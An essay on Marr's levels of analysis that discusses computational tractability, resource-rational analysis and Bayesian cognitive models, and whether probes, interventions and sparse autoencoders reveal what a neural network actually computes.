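*30 Years After Marr's Vision*, the introduction to a collection of papers on Marr's levels, describes the algorithmic level as under pressure from two groups. Some neuroscientists try to explain behaviour directly from the brain's hardware, and some Bayesian theorists, who model the mind as reasoning by the rules of probability, try to explain it from the task. Both approaches would miss part of how the switch works. A list of its parts need not reveal the pattern it shares with other switches, and the task of interpreting an ambiguous drawing doesn't determine that two components should inhibit each other.

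The neuroscientist Máté Lengyel defended Marr against Pillow at a 2019 symposium commemorating Marr's work. Lengyel (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, still finds the levels valuable nearly forty years after *Vision*. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe his position as pluralistic and as building on Marr's original insight. A pluralist of this kind can accept more than three levels, so Pillow's complaint that the number three is arbitrary does little to weaken the position.

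### Which level should researchers study first?

Pillow's other criticisms concern the order of discovery. He reads Marr as saying that the right way to study the nervous system is to analyse the problem first, then look for the algorithm and its implementation. He thinks this approach has worked for easy problems but failed for hard ones.

His easy problem is how an animal tells where a sound comes from. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. If the ears are a distance $d$ apart, sound travels at speed $c$, and the source is at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the delay is roughly

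$$\Delta t = \frac{d \sin\theta}{c}$$

If a listener's ears are 20 centimetres apart and a sound comes from 30 degrees to one side, it reaches the nearer ear about 0.3 milliseconds before the other. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way the brain could measure such delays. In his model, signals from the two ears travel towards each other past a row of cells, and each cell responds most when both signals reach it together. If the left ear hears the sound first, its signal travels further before the two meet, so the position of the most active cell indicates the direction of the source. Forty years later Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi reported delay lines of this kind in the owl's brain stem.

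Pillow rightly counts this as a success for starting with the computation, but Jeffress also considered the hardware. His proposal works because signals take time to travel along nerve fibres. An engineer with a fast digital clock would instead record the two arrival times and subtract. Both methods use the same formula for the delay, so researchers could study the task before anyone knew the circuit, but Jeffress's algorithm already depended on the properties of neurons.

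Recognising objects is the hard problem. No short formula relates an image to the name of what it shows, and Pillow thinks it is difficult even to state the task meaningfully. Marr's analysis led him to algorithms based on sign changes, blobs and the "2½-D sketch", a description of how far away the visible surfaces are and which way they face. Pillow calls these dead ends for computer vision, and programs that learn from large collections of images have since surpassed them. Meanwhile, neuroscientists recording from the brain made discoveries that no analysis of a task had predicted. These include grid cells, which fire when an animal is at regularly spaced places, and replay, in which the hippocampus repeats earlier patterns of activity.

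The failure of Marr's algorithms does not refute his account of what vision is for, just as he and Poggio could replace their first stereo algorithm and keep the theory behind it. But Pillow argues that if a careful analysis of the task keeps leading people to the wrong algorithm, it is a poor place to start, even if it is true. The evidence from recordings is more mixed, since researchers found grid cells without a theory of the task but need one to explain what the cells are for. McClamrock made the general point that what we think a system does affects which of its properties we study. Someone who took the heart for a noisemaker would study the resonance of its chambers, and someone who took a computer for a radio transmitter would ignore the difference between its 0s and 1s.

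Pillow also quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that Marr must be wrong if "the connection is the computation", as connectionists believe. If the pattern of connections is the algorithm, researchers can't find one without finding the other, and the distinction between the lower two levels has little use in the laboratory. The top level remains separate, because different patterns of connections can compute the same function. Pillow's example of sorting shows why the distinction between the lower two levels seems natural to computer scientists. They design digital computers so that a programmer can ignore the circuits, but brains evolved without any such design goal.

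Investigators do not always know the task at the outset. Shagrir and Bechtel think Marr did not go far enough here, because scientists often have to discover what a mechanism does and revise their answer as they study how it works. For example, George Beadle and Edward Tatum's field set out to explain how genes produce an organism's traits. By 1941 their experiments on the mechanism had changed their account of its task, and they described genes as producing enzymes instead. The same could happen in neuroscience. This would be consistent with the logical independence of the levels, because the facts about a task may not determine the mechanism, even if researchers learn those facts by studying it.

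Poggio came to a similar view. He recalled that the idea of levels grew out of his work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, in which they distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr replaced behaviour with computation, which Poggio thought was right. But Reichardt and Poggio had also insisted on studying all the levels at once, using each higher level to suggest experiments on the lower ones. That insistence almost disappeared from the later version. By 2012 Poggio thought researchers should emphasise the connections between levels again, and that theories of the brain should make predictions at several levels.

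Poggio's own theory of object recognition shows how a fact about the brain can prompt a theory of the task. The visual cortex processes images in a series of stages, and Poggio was puzzled that he could find no general reason for this in the mathematics of learning. He estimated that a single object can produce at least 100 million distinguishable images, from a factor of 1,000 for its position in view, 1,000 for rotation in depth, 10 for rotation in the picture plane and 10 for size. By comparison, people can probably distinguish no more than 1,000 types of dog. He proposed that the main task of this part of the brain is to learn which changes in an image to ignore, and that the stages exist to do this. A system that could ignore all these changes might learn a new face from a single example.

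So a computational theory of object recognition is possible, at least in part, though Poggio reached it with help from anatomy. In the same paper, he dismissed deep learning networks, which have many layers of units, as probably "just a distraction". He repeated Marr's argument from 1975 that a theory of neural networks has no value unless someone has said what functions the networks should compute and why, or the theory is closely tied to real anatomy and makes surprising predictions. Such networks later overtook the approaches to object recognition that had started from an analysis of the task. Marr's demand was reasonable for explaining vision, but it was a bad way to predict which research would produce machines that could recognise objects.

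## Can the task be specified without regard to limits on time and memory?

Marr suspected that networks of neurons cannot solve Horn's equations for shape from shading, and that the brain therefore computes something cruder. That limit, if it exists, is specific to neurons. Other computations would take too long on any machine, and a theorist can rule these out without knowing what the machine is made of.

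A computational-level theory describes a cognitive task as a function that people compute, for instance from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis. In a 2008 article, *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that such a theory can be true only if the function is tractable, meaning that a mind with a realistic amount of time and memory could compute it. Van Rooij later argued in a talk at the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event* (2014) that theorists can use constraints of this kind because the data alone do not determine which function people compute.

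### How fast is fast enough?

Computer scientists usually call a function tractable if some algorithm computes it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Suppose a doctor considers 60 conditions, any of which a patient may or may not have. Checking every pair of conditions for interactions takes 1,770 steps. Checking every possible combination takes $2^{60}$ steps, or more than a billion billion, which would take over 36 years at a billion steps per second. Extra hardware helps little. If 86 billion neurons each checked different combinations in parallel, the doctor could consider only about 36 more conditions than one neuron could handle in the same time.

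This standard depends very little on the device, because conventional computers of quite different designs can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown. The thesis therefore lets limits on time and memory constrain the theory of the task without tying that theory to neurons, so someone who accepts the thesis can still accept Marr's loose coupling.

Polynomial time is a rough guide, though. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is useless, and one that takes $2^n$ steps is fine if $n$ never exceeds 5. Van Rooij therefore favoured a more permissive standard, fixed-parameter tractability, which Besold and Robere (2013) also discuss in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*. It allows the running time to grow faster than polynomially with some feature of the input, provided that it grows only polynomially with the input's overall size. The function is then tractable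 wherever that feature stays small. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases that meet this standard but not the polynomial one. It also describes a case of social reasoning in which the problems people find harder are not the ones that are harder according to complexity theory.

### Does approximation help?

Many Bayesian models of the mind are intractable, meaning that they can't be computed in polynomial time. Their defenders often answer that people only approximate the Bayesian solution. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that approximating it is generally intractable too.

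Their example is a calculation that many of these models include, finding the most probable explanation. The input is a set of hypotheses $H$, a set of observations $E$ and a body of knowledge $K$ about which things make which others likely. The output is the assignment $T$ of "true" or "false" to every hypothesis that has the highest probability given the rest:

$$\arg\max_{T} \Pr(T(H) \mid E, K)$$

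For the doctor, $E$ is the symptoms and $T$ is a verdict on all 60 conditions at once. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. It is also NP-hard to find a verdict whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, even a threshold as low as 1 per cent. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that random sampling does not avoid the difficulty in general either.

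Bayesian modellers may find this hard to believe, because their approximate algorithms often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms do well only on some of the inputs that the theory covers. They recommend finding out which inputs these are and restricting the theory to them. One known restriction concerns tree width, a measure of how tangled the connections among the variables are. If each condition depends directly on at most one other, the tree width is 1. With $n$ yes-or-no variables and a tree width of $w$, a standard method takes time roughly proportional to

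$$n \times 2^{\,w+1}$$

For 60 variables and a tree width of 3, this comes to 960. The calculation is still exact, but the set of cases that people can handle, according to the theory, has changed, and that set is part of the theory of the task.

Other kinds of model share this problem with Bayesian ones. A list of supposedly intractable theories in van Rooij (2018) also includes accounts of planning, grammar learning, categorisation by simplicity and visual matching. So a theory's intractability is no reason to prefer a rival unless someone has shown that the rival is tractable over the same range of inputs.

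### Which complexity assumptions do these arguments need?

Calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it were false, finding the most probable explanation would count as tractable by the polynomial standard.

Some arguments need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Pilipczuk (2017) explains in *ETH and SETH lower bounds* that P ≠ NP can show that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but seems too weak to show whether the best algorithm takes $1.6^n$ steps or far fewer. For that, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not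 C". Kovacs-Deak (2021) cites an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes about $1.308^n$ steps, which is $2^{0.387n}$. According to the hypothesis, better algorithms could lower the 0.387, but not all the way to zero.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reported in a post called "The Exponential Time Refutation" on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). The new algorithm's running time, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, grows roughly like

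$$\exp\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, which is what the hypothesis ruled out, but the running time is still far from polynomial. Taken literally, with natural logarithms and no constants, the formula falls below $1.308^n$ only when $n$ passes about a million. The refutation therefore gives no reason to think that a brain could solve large NP-hard problems.

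| Claim | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds the most probable explanation in every network | P ≠ NP | Open |
| For some problems, keeping a given feature of the input small does not give fixed-parameter tractability | FPT ≠ W[1], a counterpart of P ≠ NP | Unproved |
| 3-SAT and problems like it need time exponential in $n$ | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |

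The hypothesis implied both of the other assumptions, but its failure refutes neither, so the main tractability argument is unaffected. One argument about Bayesian networks does lose its support. In 2010, Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag used the hypothesis to argue that fast inference in networks of arbitrary shape requires a small tree width, and Kwisthout (2015) extended the result to a related problem. Networks with a large tree width might now turn out to be more manageable than the hypothesis implied. It remains certain that a small tree width is sufficient, because an existing algorithm performs fast inference in such networks.

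### How many samples are worth taking?

A tractable function may still take too much time or memory to compute in full. In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) propose resource-rational analysis for such cases. Anderson's rational analysis included assumptions about computational limits in its description of the problem. Griffiths and colleagues think this blurs the levels, and they prefer to define the problem and its ideal solution as if there were no such limits. The theorist then assumes a set of basic mental operations, each of which uses some time or memory, and works out which sequence of them would serve a person best. The theorist revises the problem or the operations until the predictions match behaviour, and can then ask how the mind carries out the operations.

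The best sequence $c$ is the one with the highest value of computation:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{B \mid c}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,Q(s,a) \mid B\,]\right] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $B$ is what the person believes after computing, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The first term is the reward the person can expect from choosing the action that looks best given $B$.

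For example, suppose that one of two doors hides a prize, and that everything a person knows makes it 70 per cent likely to be the left one. The ideal solution is always to choose left, which succeeds with probability 0.70. But suppose the person cannot consult this probability directly and can only imagine where the prize might be, with "left" coming to mind 70 per cent of the time. Someone who follows a single sample of this kind succeeds with probability

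$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

With three samples, the majority favours the left door with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$, so following the majority succeeds with probability

$$0.784 \times 0.7 + 0.216 \times 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

Two more samples add only another 0.02. The table shows the effect of deducting 0.02 of a prize for every sample. Its last column instead accounts for the time spent sampling when someone plays repeatedly. It assumes that opening a door takes two seconds and drawing a sample takes a tenth of a second.

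| Samples | Chance of success | Chance minus cost | Prizes per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.554 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 15.2 |

One sample is best in both columns, and it remains best for any sampling cost between about 0.017 and 0.08 of a prize. At lower costs, more samples are worthwhile, and with no cost, the person should keep sampling until the choice is almost always left.

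In 2014, Edward Vul and three colleagues, including Griffiths and Goodman, found that the best number of samples for choices of this kind was close to one across a wide range of realistic sampling times. Someone who follows one sample chooses the left door 70 per cent of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. On this analysis, probability matching is a sensible way to save time, even though it looks irrational compared with the ideal solution. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue more generally that such models can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

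The explanation works best for a choice that a person makes once. In a hundred identical rounds, someone who drew one sample each time would imagine the left door about 70 times. If they kept count, they could soon stop sampling, always choose left and do better. To explain why people might keep matching, the theorist has to add another assumption, such as a limit on memory. Each added assumption may be reasonable, but it gives the theorist more ways to fit the data.

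The example also assumes that perfect samples are available. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that drawing even one can be very hard, and they compare the assumption to having an "oracle" that solves part of the problem. They then replace the oracle with a cruder procedure that starts with a guess and repeatedly considers small changes to it. If changes take time, the best policy is often to stop early, which leaves the answer too close to the guess. People make this error when they estimate unfamiliar quantities, and psychologists call it anchoring.

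Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that resource rationality moves the problem of intractability instead of solving it. Something has to find the best algorithm, and if that was evolution, its search may have been intractable too. A defender can answer that evolution and learning only needed to find a good algorithm. That seems plausible, but resource rationality predicts behaviour by deriving the best algorithm, so its predictions become less reliable the further people's actual algorithms fall short of the best one.

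### Must the brain compute the function exactly?

Someone who follows one sample does not always choose the likelier door, so "choose the likelier door" may not be a true theory of what they compute. It is false if, as Blokpoel demands, the lower level must compute the higher-level function exactly. The correct theory would then be "choose each door with the probability that it hides the prize". If sampling took fewer resources and the person began to take three samples, the theory would have to change again, because they would now choose left with probability 0.784.

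Cooper and Peebles also want the levels to be consistent, but their objection that requiring exact implementation puts too much into the computational level applies here as it did to the six-digit cash register. On a looser view like theirs, "choose the likelier door" can remain the theory of the task, while the time sampling takes explains why people fall short of it. Without the ideal solution, we could not explain what the samples are for or predict that people will take more of them when more is at stake.

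Blokpoel's demand does have the advantage of settling when a theory of the task is false. If any departure from the function is acceptable, almost any algorithm counts as computing almost any function, so a looser view needs a standard for how closely an algorithm must approximate the function. Computer scientists typically require an approximation to come within a guaranteed distance of the best solution, but Kwisthout and colleagues show that meeting such a guarantee can itself be intractable.

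Restricting the inputs can sometimes satisfy both sides. If the conditions a doctor encounters interact in simple ways, the doctor's brain may compute the most probable explanation exactly in every case that arises. The restriction is then a fact about patients, and it belongs in a theory of the task just as Marr's facts about shopping do. But if patients' conditions interact in complicated ways and the theorist excludes those cases only because the algorithm fails on them, Cooper and Peebles's complaint still applies.

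### Bayesian models without a mechanism

Resource-rational analysis was partly a response to a dispute about theories that stop at the computational level. In a 2011 article, *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised Bayesian models that explain behaviour as the best response to an environment and leave out how the mind produces it. As Love (2015) summarises their argument in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, such models leave out evidence from reaction times, physiology, brain imaging and much of child development. If a model fails to match behaviour, the theorist can change the assumed goal or environment until the behaviour counts as optimal again, so nobody tests whether people are rational. Theorists who use these models also appeal to natural selection but neglect what it works on, including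 an organism's history and the time and energy a mechanism uses.

Bayesian theorists have replied that they never set out to describe mechanisms. Bechtel and Shagrir quote some who say they are concerned with the functional capacities of human inference rather than with particular psychological processes. According to Drayson's *Marr's Levels and Ontology*, others go further and treat the models as useful instruments, because the models idealise so much. Both replies explain why a Bayesian may set reaction times aside. They do less to answer the charge that the models are too easy to adjust, since a theorist who sets most kinds of evidence aside has fewer ways to find out that a model is wrong. In *Thirty years after Marr's Vision*, Peebles and Cooper (2014) report a related objection from Anderson, a vision scientist, that many Bayesian accounts do not distinguish tasks that natural selection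 shaped from by-products, and that there is no reason to expect people to perform a by-product optimally.

Griffiths and colleagues give a better reply by turning the ideal model into a testable claim about process. John Anderson had proposed that people sort objects into groups one object at a time, keeping only one grouping in mind. The ideal is to average over every possible grouping. Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Danielle Navarro approximated this average by sampling groupings. The model comes close to the ideal with many samples, but with few, its answer depends on the order in which the objects appear. Experimenters can check whether people's answers also depend on that order.

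Love doubts that limited capacity explains enough. On some tasks people do worse when they have more capacity or think harder. Children, old people and patients with brain damage also differ from healthy young adults in several ways, and a model that can vary only one number, such as how many samples people draw, is unlikely to capture all of them. Griffiths and colleagues also allow for how much energy, memory and attention people use, though each added factor is one more thing a theorist can adjust after a failed prediction.

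Love prefers to start with the algorithm and use evidence about the brain to choose among candidates. Psychologists have debated for decades whether people classify a new object by comparing it with remembered examples or with an abstract summary of the category. In one well-known task, both models fit people's choices very well. Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love scanned people's brains during this task and tested which model's changing internal states they could predict better from the brain activity. They could better predict the states of the model that uses remembered examples. Evidence from the implementation level can therefore help researchers choose between algorithms that fit behaviour equally well, although this study compared only two models specified in advance.

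A Bayesian can also accept this result, because Lei Shi and colleagues had shown that such models can approximate Bayesian inference by using the remembered examples as samples. Griffiths and colleagues think the real disagreement between Bayesians and their connectionist critics is about which representations the brain performs its statistics on. Resource-rational analysis does not yet answer that question. It finds the best algorithm for a given set of operations and the resources each one needs, but an operation that needs few resources with one representation may need many with another, so the theorist has to assume something about the representation before working out which algorithm is best.

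## Do a neural network's internal representations show what it computes?

Anderson's difficulty was that nobody could look inside the mind. Researchers who study an artificial neural network can record every activation on every input, and many hope to learn from these records what the network computes. This inference can fail even for a linear network.

Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$ to get its hidden activations, and multiplies those by $W_2$ to get its output:

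$$\text{output} = W_2 W_1 x$$

Now choose any invertible matrix $G$, replace $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and replace $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$. Since $G^{-1}$ undoes $G$,

$$(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)\,x = W_2W_1x$$

The new network gives the same output as the original for every input, but its hidden activations differ. This is another instance of the mimicry theorem, with $G$ translating between the codes.

Take a network that adds two prices. Let $W_1$ be the identity matrix, so the two hidden units hold the two prices, and let $W_2 = [1 \;\; 1]$. If $G$ multiplies the first unit's activation by 10, the new output weights are $[0.1 \;\; 1]$.

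| Bill | Output of both networks | Original activations | Activations after $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 and 4 | 7 | (3, 4) | (30, 4) |
| B: 4 and 4 | 8 | (4, 4) | (40, 4) |
| C: 3 and 7 | 10 | (3, 7) | (30, 7) |

In the original network, bill A is at a distance of 1 from B and 3 from C. In the rescaled network, it is 10 from B and still 3 from C. Someone who grouped the bills by how similar their activations are would put A with B in the first network and with C in the second, although both networks only add. Rotating the activations leaves these distances unchanged, which is why researchers often use them to compare networks, but rescaling can change them, as it does here.

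### When does the task determine the representation?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every pair of weight matrices that lets a two-layer linear network perform a given task as well as possible, provided its hidden layer is large enough. In many of these solutions, the hidden activations can be almost anything. In one example, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy while its hidden activations for those items form the outline of an elephant. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data alone determine the similarities among its activations, and task-agnostic if those similarities depend on which solution the network happens to have.

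They then looked for requirements that would force a network to use a task-specific representation. Performing well on new data does not require one, because the output for a new input depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $G$ does not change. Noise in the inputs also affects the output only through that product, so a network can be robust to it with a task-agnostic representation.

Noise in the weights is different. Suppose that both weights through which the first price passes are too high by 0.01. For bill A, the original adder then gives

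$$1.01 \times 1.01 \times 3 + 4 \approx 7.06$$

while the rescaled one gives

$$10.01 \times 0.11 \times 3 + 4 \approx 7.30$$

Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions most robust to this kind of noise keep the hidden activations and output weights as small as possible overall, and that these solutions are all task-specific. In such an adder, the hidden activations vary only with the total, so a bill of 3 and 4 produces the same activations as a bill of 4 and 3. A researcher could reasonably guess from these activations that the network adds. The representation still doesn't match the task perfectly, because a network that keeps all its weights small instead can have a different set of similarities for the same task.

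Nonlinear networks have similar freedom, though nobody has a complete description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave to any training image. This network was artificially constructed, and the proofs cover which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Training from small random weights tends to produce small-weight solutions, so ordinary networks are probably closer to the task-specific kind than this example suggests.

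### An easy feature and a hard one

Ordinary training also distorts representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks learned to output both perfectly, including on lists not seen in training.

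The experimenters then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. They used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value, and calculated the share of the activations' variance that the prediction explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later gave the shares as over 50 per cent for the easy feature and about 5 per cent for the hard one. Yet the two features have the same role at that layer, since each determines one output. If each feature shifted the activations along a direction of its own, a tenfold difference in variance would mean that the easy feature's shift was about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as large. The output weights can compensate for that, just as $[0.1 \;\; 1]$ compensated for the rescaled price.

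Many common analysis methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the top two components, the inputs fell into two clean clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. A researcher relying on the plot would have missed that the network also computed the hard feature. With only those two components left in its hidden layer, a network still output the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better.

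Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists often use to compare networks with brains, can also mislead. It measures the distance between each system's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two sets of distances. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features even looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

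The gap exists partly because networks learn the easy feature first, and it narrowed when the experimenters taught them the hard one first. It also exists because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For instance, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. These methods produce different activations. When the experimenters taught the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. The 5 per cent is therefore partly a result of measuring only the variance due to the feature's final value and leaving out the variance due to the intermediate steps. But the experimenters could include those steps only because they already knew the feature.

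The preference for easy features is common but not universal. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it had learned colour first. Lampinen and colleagues found that reversing a network's answer took a smaller change to its activations for the hard feature than for the easy one, which suggests that noise would disrupt the hard feature more easily. Variance may therefore carry some information about how robustly a network represents a feature, but it is a poor guide to whether the network computes that feature.

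### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how far representation and computation can come apart. This is a kind of encryption that allows a machine to calculate with data without decrypting them. A simple scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 gives the idea. Someone picks a secret odd number $p$, and encrypts a binary digit $m$ by choosing a small random number $r$ and a large random number $q$ and storing

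$$c = m + 2r + pq$$

To decrypt $c$, they divide it by $p$. An even remainder means 0, and an odd remainder means 1. If $p$ is 101, 712 and 1,215 can both stand for 1, because $712 = 1 + 4 + 707$ and $1215 = 1 + 2 + 1212$. Their sum, 1,927, leaves a remainder of 8, so it decrypts to 0. Their product, 865,080, leaves a remainder of 15, so it decrypts to 1. Decrypting a sum of encrypted digits therefore shows whether an odd number of them were 1, and decrypting a product shows whether they were all 1. Addition, multiplication and a constant 1 are enough to build any logical circuit, as long as the remainders don't grow past $p$.

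A machine could compute the hard feature from the experiment in this way, by adding four encrypted inputs, and it wouldn't need the key. An observer without the key could learn nothing useful from the machine's stored numbers. Even knowing whether a number is odd or even wouldn't help, since 712 and 1,215 stand for the same digit.

No one suggests that ordinary training produces networks like this. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that the need for efficiency may be one reason brains and trained networks have simpler formats. The example still shows that a system can compute with information in a form that an observer could not easily read.

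### Information that a network does not use

The opposite mismatch is much more common. In the original adder, the hidden activations for bill A are (3, 4). An observer can decode the difference between the two prices by applying the weights $[1 \;\; {-1}]$ to these activations, which gives −1, but the network's own output weights discard that difference.

Researchers have long decoded information from networks with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. In the late 2010s, they found that probes could recover many grammatical properties from networks that process language, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records that researchers often took a simple probe's success as a sign that the network used the property.

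Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this assumption with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with about 82 per cent accuracy in the simplest network, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was almost the same when the training sentences were in both tenses. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent.

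A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Lampinen and colleagues decoded their easy feature with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the distinction between the availability of information and its causal use well established.

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations and observe the output. If someone adds 1 to the adder's first unit and subtracts 1 from its second, the difference between the prices changes by 2 but the output stays at 7, so the network doesn't use the difference. Lampinen and colleagues similarly took the average change in activations associated with each of their two features and added it to the activations for other inputs. This reversed the network's answer about that feature and left the other answer unchanged, unless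 the change was extremely large.

Interventions like these are better evidence than probes, but researchers can only intervene on candidates they have already found, usually with tools that favour high-variance features. A strong intervention may also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output, so that experimenters think the mechanism they found is the only one.

An intervention can even work for the wrong reason, as Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose one unit is 1 for past-tense sentences and −1 for present-tense ones, but has no effect on the output. A second unit can affect the output, but it is 0 for every normal input. An experimenter suspects that the network represents tense along the diagonal between the two units, and copies the activation in that direction from a past-tense sentence to a present-tense one.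 The present-tense sentence's activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes as the experimenter predicted. But that change comes entirely from the second unit, which carries no information about tense on normal inputs.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the network's own variables?

Probes require a researcher to guess in advance what a network might represent. Sparse autoencoders were meant to remove the guesswork. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units, by spreading each feature over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It turns a list of activations $a$ into a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are 0, and reconstructs the activations from it:

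$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b) \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each entry of $z$ and try to give it a meaning.

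This procedure uses no information about what the network does with its activations. For this reason, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued in their 2025 post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns in them, rather than "features of the model", which the network's own computations use.

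In one of their examples, a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder can describe each object with two active features, such as "red" and "square", or with one, "red square". The penalty on active features favours the second description, so the autoencoder learns four compound features that the network doesn't use. It would learn separate features if three colours and three shapes were active at once, because it would then need nine compound features but only six separate ones. In either case, the autoencoder learns the shorter description, but the later layers might use the longer one.

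Another example is a layer of ten units that together approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten activations, but all ten vary with $x$, and the activations alone don't show which sum it uses. Data can also contain patterns that a network doesn't use. If every input $(x, y)$ lies on a complicated curve, the activations may lie on one too, even if the network processes $x$ and $y$ separately.

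The result stated in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) fits this worry. The metrics measure how well a verbal explanation of an autoencoder's feature predicts when the feature is active. A network with random weights has learned no variables, so if its features score as well as a trained network's, a good score can't show that an autoencoder has found what a network learned.

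Users of sparse autoencoders answer that they can test the features by intervening on them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) cites evidence that such features affect a network's behaviour, and takes this to suggest that they capture genuine computational structure. Chughtai and Bushnaq reply that a feature that merely resembles one of the network's own will also have an effect. Their example of coloured shapes supports this, because activating "red square" makes the later layers read both "red" and "square", as one would expect if "red square" were one of the network's own features.

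Stricter tests may not help here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends three checks on a feature: whether removing it removes the corresponding concept from the network's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. The "red square" feature would seem to pass all three. We would have to examine how the later layers respond to different combinations of colour and shape to discover that the network handles them separately.

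A commenter on the post thought the mistake would do little harm, because someone who knows what "red square" and "red circle" each contribute to later layers also knows what "red" contributes. The commenter added that knowing which human concepts a network represents would already be a great achievement. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same argument would defend the raw activations of single units, since these contain everything the network uses and one can always work out the rest from later layers. That comparison seems too hasty, because a list of recognisable concepts is a much better starting point than thousands of unlabelled numbers. But the commenter's argument concedes Chughtai and Bushnaq's main claim, that the activations of one layer are not enough. They accepted that their argument was not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

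*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends a use that is easier to defend. An autoencoder can suggest a concept that nobody had thought to look for, and researchers can then test it by other means. But it may still miss important features. Lampinen and colleagues warned that the reconstruction error favours features with high variance, so leaving out a low-variance feature, like their hard one, increases the error only slightly.

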